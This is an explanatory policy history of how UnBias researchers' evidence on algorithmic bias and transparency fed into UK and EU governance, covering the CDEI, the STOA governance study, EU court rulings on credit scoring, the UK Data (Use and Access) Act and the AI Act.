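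The government published its reply to the Commons on 10 September 2018, seven weeks after the usual two-month deadline. Computer Weekly's *Government positive to Science and Technology Committee's report on algorithms* (2018) called it "overwhelmingly positive", while Civil Service World's *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'* reported no plans for a legally binding way to challenge algorithmic decisions. Both readings were reasonable. Ministers agreed that the CDEI should look at bias, and fairness was already one of six themes for its work. But they avoided almost everything that would have bound the government itself, including the list of algorithms and the responsible minister.

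UKAuthority's *Government swerves MPs call for algorithm list* reported that ministers answered MPs' request for a list of algorithms by citing the Data Ethics Framework. This guidance encourages officials to be open about their algorithms "where possible", which leaves the decision to the officials. Ministers also would not make evaluating auditing tools the CDEI's first task, although MPs had called such tools urgent.

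The Register's *MPs' proposal to cash in on public-private algos given a solid 'maybe'* (2018) suggested that the delay had helped the government, because it could point to plans already under way instead of answering the awkward recommendations. Norman Lamb, the committee's chair, was evidently dissatisfied too. He wrote to the Information Commissioner to ask about the legal right to challenge decisions, according to Civil Service World's *Science committee chair seeks clarity on ICO's role in algorithms oversight*. Parliament did not change the general law on automated decisions until 2025.

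### The CDEI and the transparency standard

Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute's *Policy Impact* lists UnBias researcher Koene as a co-author of the CDEI's July 2019 summary of research on bias in algorithmic decision-making. This is a closer connection than a footnote in a committee report, because the CDEI was then preparing its own review of the subject. But a summary of existing research is only one input to a review, so Koene's co-authorship doesn't show where the review's recommendations came from.

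The review covered policing, financial services, recruitment and local government. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) explained in *CDEI Bias Review* (2019) that all four involve significant decisions about individuals, a history of biased human decisions and growing use of machine learning. In its final report in 2020, the CDEI proposed a mandatory duty of transparency for public bodies wherever an algorithm had "a significant influence on significant decisions" about individuals. This wording includes software that only advises an official. The GDPR right to challenge left out such software, and UnBias had asked MPs to consider it in 2017.

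Ministers did not accept the duty at first. The UK government's *Update on algorithmic bias* (2021) noted the proposal and promised pilots of transparency measures later that year. It also described a new purchasing system for AI, under which suppliers were expected to follow the Data Ethics Framework and be open about how they had built a service. The requirements mentioned audits but did not call for an independent body to carry them out.

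On 29 November 2021 the government announced what became the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Public bodies that follow the standard publish a record of what an algorithmic tool does, why they use it and how it affects decisions. The ministerial statement in Hansard (2021) names several organisations that had called for greater transparency, including the CDEI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute. It does not name UnBias, but the list was only meant to give examples.

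In February 2024 the government said that it would require central departments to use the standard. The published records come close to the list that MPs had requested almost six years earlier. They also resemble the food labels in ALG0049, since they give outsiders some information about a system without disclosing its code. Someone who suspects that a tool is biased can learn from its record that the tool exists and whom to ask about it, but each organisation writes its own records, so they don't replace an independent examination.

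Similarly, Data in Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) introduced a refreshed Data Ethics Framework with a self-assessment tool, so government teams still assess their own work.

The CDEI never became the permanent watchdog that the Commons committee had hoped for. In 2018 the government planned to give it a basis in law, and MPs wanted that law to require an annual report to Parliament. In February 2020, according to Parallel Parliament's *Algorithms* (2020), a minister still only noted calls for a statutory body to advise regulators. A year later the government was reconsidering the CDEI's role, and its first chair and board left in July 2021. By then ministers were emphasising practical projects, and the UK government's *Letter to CDEI Chair Roger Taylor* (2021) singled out the CDEI's work on data sharing and self-driving vehicles. In February 2024 the government renamed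 the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had never received a basis in law, so it could advise public bodies and companies but not make them open their systems to inspection.

### Later inquiries

In a follow-up report in December 2020, the Lords now recommended that the CDEI publish national standards for ethical AI, including one framework for developers that would deal with prejudice and bias. Koene's group was writing a standard with a similar purpose, but the recommendation didn't mention it. The Lords still opposed regulation that would apply to all sectors, and asked the Information Commissioner to train the staff of existing regulators by July 2021.

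The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) did not commit to the national standards. The government referred to existing guidance and passed the training proposal to a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations, whose work might or might not lead to a course.

UnBias members kept writing to Parliament after the project had reported. In 2020, McAuley, Koene and Chen mentioned UnBias as part of their background in *Written evidence* to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had asked about the human rights implications of the government's response to COVID-19. In 2021, Horizon also contributed to a Lords inquiry on new technologies in the justice system.

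In 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights began public hearings for an inquiry into AI. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, submitted as evidence by Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, answers a question about how AI can affect individual rights "for good or ill". Most of the authors were from the University of Southampton, and one headed Responsible AI UK. The committee also asked two American academics, Ethan Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy, what AI might become. Its inquiry was therefore broader than the Commons committee's in 2017, when MPs asked mainly about decisions on matters such as loans, jobs and prison sentences.

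## What did UnBias researchers contribute to European policy, and how has the law moved since?

The UnBias team's largest piece of policy work was a study for the European Parliament, led by Koene, on how to govern algorithms. The request came at the start of 2018, before either Westminster committee had reported. The study goes much further than the 2017 evidence, most obviously in recommending a regulator that could reject dangerous systems. The EU and the UK have since changed their rules on automated decisions, and those rules have diverged.

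### A study for the European Parliament

According to UnBias' *Presentation of “a governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency”* (2018), the European Parliamentary Research Service approached the team directly, and the team presented its report to members of the Parliament on 25 October 2018. STOA (2019), the Parliament's panel for assessing science and technology, reports that its chair, the Greek member Eva Kaili, requested the study. Kaili also requested a companion study on the technology, which two researchers at the French institute Inria wrote. The service published the UnBias study in April 2019 as *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019). According to UnBias' *About us*, the project had ended in December 2018.

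Nine people wrote the study. Koene, the main author, had signed the 2017 Commons evidence, ALG0049, with Helena Webb and Menisha Patel of Oxford. The other six, who had not signed it, were two more people from Oxford, two from the AI Now Institute in New York, Chris Clifton of Purdue University and Yohko Hatada of EMLS RI. UnBias lists the study among its publications. A disclaimer makes the authors solely responsible for the content, so the study is not the Parliament's position.

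For this literature review, the researchers searched Google Scholar and Web of Science and followed up citations, first on technical ways to make algorithms more transparent, then on their social effects, and finally on proposals for governing them. They did not test any of the proposals, so the study is a good guide to what experts were suggesting in 2018 but a weaker one to what would work.

### Transparency as a tool

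In ALG0049, the researchers had called meaningful transparency essential. The European Parliamentary Research Service study treats transparency as a tool that has drawbacks and suits some purposes better than others. It defines transparency as insight into one or more aspects of a system, such as its code, logic, goals or variables. This insight can be global, explaining how the system behaves for any input, or local, explaining why one input led to one result.

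The study defines accountability as a governance structure in which an organisation commits itself to legal and ethical obligations, shows insiders and outsiders that it is meeting them, and remedies any failures. Transparency provides information for this, but a person or company that can be held legally responsible must ultimately answer for the system.

Koene and his co-authors accepted that some useful systems would stay opaque. They gave the example of software that predicts heart disease from scans of the retina. It might beat human experts for white patients but do much worse for people of colour. If the operator had to declare the system's goal and its results were monitored by group, the problem would show up even if nobody could explain how the software reads a scan. Doctors might keep using it for white patients while its developers look for a fix.

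This is a change from 2017, when the researchers wanted openness that everyone affected could use. Published error rates help a regulator far more than a patient who doubts a result. For individual cases, the study suggests counterfactuals, which the UK health department had also favoured. An American credit-scoring company already offered consumers a simulator that showed how paying off debt might affect their score.

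### The four policy options

The first option is to raise public awareness. It draws on the Youth Juries. Horizon Digital Economy Research had told MPs that teenagers there asked for digital education that went beyond online safety. The study recommends teaching "algorithmic literacy", including what data does and why the goal a system optimises matters. It also recommends short, standard notices about the algorithms behind a decision, similar to nutrition labels.

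The rest of this option was new. Koene and the co-authors wanted computing resources and technical experts for journalists who investigate algorithms, as ProPublica had done with COMPAS. They also wanted to protect whistleblowers, and to protect people from prosecution if they infringed copyright or breached a website's terms of service in the public interest.

The second option is to require public bodies to carry out algorithmic impact assessments. The AI Now Institute had already proposed these to a New York City task force, and two of its researchers co-wrote the study, so the idea did not start with UnBias.

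A council that wanted software to allocate housing, for example, would first publish its definition of an algorithmic system. The definition should cover the housing tool but not a spell-checker. The council would then:

1. announce what the tool is for and how it plans to use it, or publish its reasons for not assessing it
2. assess the tool for errors, bias and harm to particular communities, and publish the results with a plan for dealing with them
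3. publish a plan for giving outside researchers continuing access, for instance within six months of launch
4. invite comments from the public
5. publish a final version that responds to the comments
6. repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years
7. let people challenge it if it ignored a foreseeable problem or wrongly exempted the tool.

The council would start before it signed a contract, so it could still reject a supplier who refused to hand over a list of datasets, an account of known flaws and a test version. This would partly solve the problem described in ALG0049, that nobody sees the code and the training data together, because the buyer would at least have the power to demand both.

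The third option, for private companies, is a specialised regulator, which the study recommends. It would sort systems by how much harm they could do and whether that harm could be reversed, advise other regulators, and investigate suspected violations of rights. Companies whose systems could cause severe, irreversible harm would have to produce an impact assessment, which they could submit in confidence. In the most sensitive fields, such as private health care, the regulator could reject the proposed use. UnBias had passed on the idea of a confidential audit to MPs as a "recurring suggestion", and the study recommends one carried out by a public authority, with a penalty for failing it.

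Systems with medium-severity, irreversible effects would instead come under strict liability, which a company could reduce by having its system certified. In the study's example, someone refused insurance would only have to show the harm, and the insurer would then have to prove that it had valid grounds. That only shifts the burden of proof, which is probably what the authors wanted. Under actual strict liability, valid grounds would be no defence, and the insurer would owe money to everyone it rightly turned down. The study is also unclear about which systems the rule would cover, since its main text proposes greater liability in exchange for less transparency for low-risk systems, while its recommendation mentions only medium-risk ones.

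Under the fourth, international option, Koene and the co-authors proposed a permanent Algorithm Governance Forum and urged the EU, in trade negotiations, to protect regulators' access to algorithms. Japan and the United States had both made proposals at the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect source code or proprietary algorithms from disclosure. Koene had written a briefing on this for the WTO's public forum in October 2018. Neither whistleblowers nor trade deals had appeared in ALG0049.

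### Costs and objections

The European Parliamentary Research Service study discusses several drawbacks of its own proposals. Regulators need expert staff, and companies need people and procedures to comply. Disclosure can expose trade secrets or personal data, and it can help people manipulate a system. Requiring explanations may also push developers towards a less accurate method. The study compares this to car design, where a thicker chassis makes a car safer in a crash but increases its fuel use.

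They answered mainly that, in their view, requiring impact assessments for most private uses would cost more than the risks justified. They also suggested that stricter testing might save some money later on maintenance.

Certification is more awkward because software can change while it is being certified. The study cites an evaluation of security certificates for consumer software, which found that companies in a hurry often shipped a later version than the one being examined. A certificate for a system that keeps learning could go out of date even faster. Outside audits might also become an unpaid burden on researchers and community groups, so the study suggests public funding.

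The study reports that letting industry help write the rules poses a risk to smaller companies, because established firms could negotiate standards that keep newcomers out. Koene wrote about small firms again a year later, in a reply to the European Commission.

### The reply to the Commission's White Paper

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, an early step towards the AI Act. McAuley, Koene and Chen (2020) submitted *Response to the Public Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper*, one of more than 1,200 replies. They wrote that most small firms lack the skills to compare AI products and the resources to negotiate a tailored one. Suppliers often sell AI services "as is", which gives small customers little chance to anticipate side effects. They wanted training for small firms, and they wanted any new label for AI products to fit in with existing certificates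 so that firms would not have to duplicate work.

McAuley and colleagues told the Commission that new legislation was needed, with compulsory requirements only for high-risk uses, a much firmer position than UnBias had taken in 2017. They rejected the Commission's method of deciding which uses were high-risk and wanted the EU to keep measuring how supposedly low-risk systems affected different groups. They chose outside assessment of high-risk systems before sale and did not tick the box for self-assessment. They opposed facial recognition in public places until the EU had specific rules for it.

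The Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute lists three other European submissions from 2020, two to the European Data Protection Board and one on the Commission's data strategy, but names no authors for them. They therefore count here as the institute's work, not UnBias's.

### The Council of Europe study

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and the UK still belongs to it. At the end of ALG0049, the researchers pointed MPs to a draft of the Council's *Study on the Human Rights Dimensions of Algorithms* (2017), which one of its expert committees was preparing with Ben Wagner as rapporteur. The team already knew of Wagner's work, since UnBias' *Algorithms transparency and accountability in the digital economy event* (2016) reports on a European Parliament meeting where Wagner spoke.

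In paragraph 46 of its report, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted the study's point that developers may not know how others will use their tools, while the users may not understand how the tools work. The paragraph mistakenly credits the European Commission, and only the footnote correctly names the Council of Europe.

The evidence doesn't show that UnBias led the committee to the study. The footnote cites the final version of October 2017, six months after ALG0049. The Council of Europe's experts were still revising the last chapters that September, when they agreed to add proposals for governments. The study was public, so MPs or their staff could have found it without UnBias.

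The Council of Europe later asked another expert committee to prepare a possible standard based on the study. Its member governments adopted a recommendation on algorithms and human rights on 8 April 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *News (Algorithms and Human Rights)*. UnBias's publication list includes no submission to either committee.

### When is a score a decision?

In paragraph 20 of ALG0049, the researchers left open how courts would interpret the GDPR's limits on automated decisions and whether the UK would follow the EU's interpretation after Brexit. Koene raised the first question again with the Lords, but not the one about Brexit.

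Koene and his co-authors doubted in a 2019 study for the European Parliamentary Research Service that the GDPR would be enough, because Article 22 did not apply if a person had any meaningful input into a decision. They pointed to a 2016 French law that avoids this problem. It requires public bodies to explain, on request, how an algorithm contributed to a decision about someone, even if the algorithm only made a recommendation. The law does not cover private companies.

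The EU Court of Justice then narrowed the gap in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a person in Germany after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency disclosed the score and the general method but not the weight of each factor, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation from either company, because the lender can't explain a score it didn't calculate and the agency would owe no explanation for a loan it hadn't refused. The ruling covers much of what UnBias had worried about in 2017, when it seemed that a human signing off on a decision would exempt it from the GDPR right. But the court did not set a threshold for "strongly", so although the ruling clearly covers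 a bank that almost always follows the score, it might not cover one whose staff often overrule it.

The second ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, followed on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to learn which procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complicated formula or a description of every step would not.

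If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. UnBias had also wanted explanations that people could use and confidential inspection by a neutral body. But the court's procedure begins with one person's complaint, so it may never reveal a pattern that disadvantages a whole group. The ruling largely settles whether a right to explanation exists, at least for decisions under Article 22.

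### The UK goes its own way

Neither ruling binds British courts, although the courts may take them into account. The UK has also changed the text that the rulings interpret. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on 19 June 2025, and its rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

The EU version of Article 22 bans significant decisions based solely on automated processing, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The UK now keeps a similar ban only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. An organisation can make other automated decisions on most of the usual legal grounds, including its own legitimate interests. It must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

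British law is clearer about when a decision counts as solely automated, which is when no person was meaningfully involved. A decision is therefore still solely automated if an official simply approves every score. Anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A British court could therefore reach much the same result as in SCHUFA. However, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could also move British law further from EU law.

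### The AI Act and the STOA options

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to their use. Its high-risk list includes recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits and many police uses. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts.

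Article 86 of the Act comes closest to addressing the concern in ALG0049 about algorithms that only advise. If an organisation relies on the output of a listed system for a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even if the decision was not fully automated.

Other parts of the Act resemble the STOA options, but the study collected existing proposals, so the resemblance doesn't show that legislators drew on it. Public bodies must assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before using them, as must banks that score borrowers and companies that price life or health insurance, and they must report the results to an authority. Unlike the STOA proposal, the Act does not require a public comment period or continuing access for independent researchers, so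 it would give less to the housing applicants in the earlier example.

The Act also relies on national authorities instead of one specialised regulator for algorithms, and it lets most providers of listed systems check their own compliance. McAuley and colleagues had asked for outside assessment, which the Act requires mainly for certain biometric systems and for products that already needed it. Self-assessment is cheaper, especially for small firms, but it means providers judge their own work until an authority investigates.

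The EU has made the least progress on liability. The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A separate directive extends strict liability for defective products to software sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would help someone hurt by a faulty robot but not the person refused insurance in the STOA study's example.
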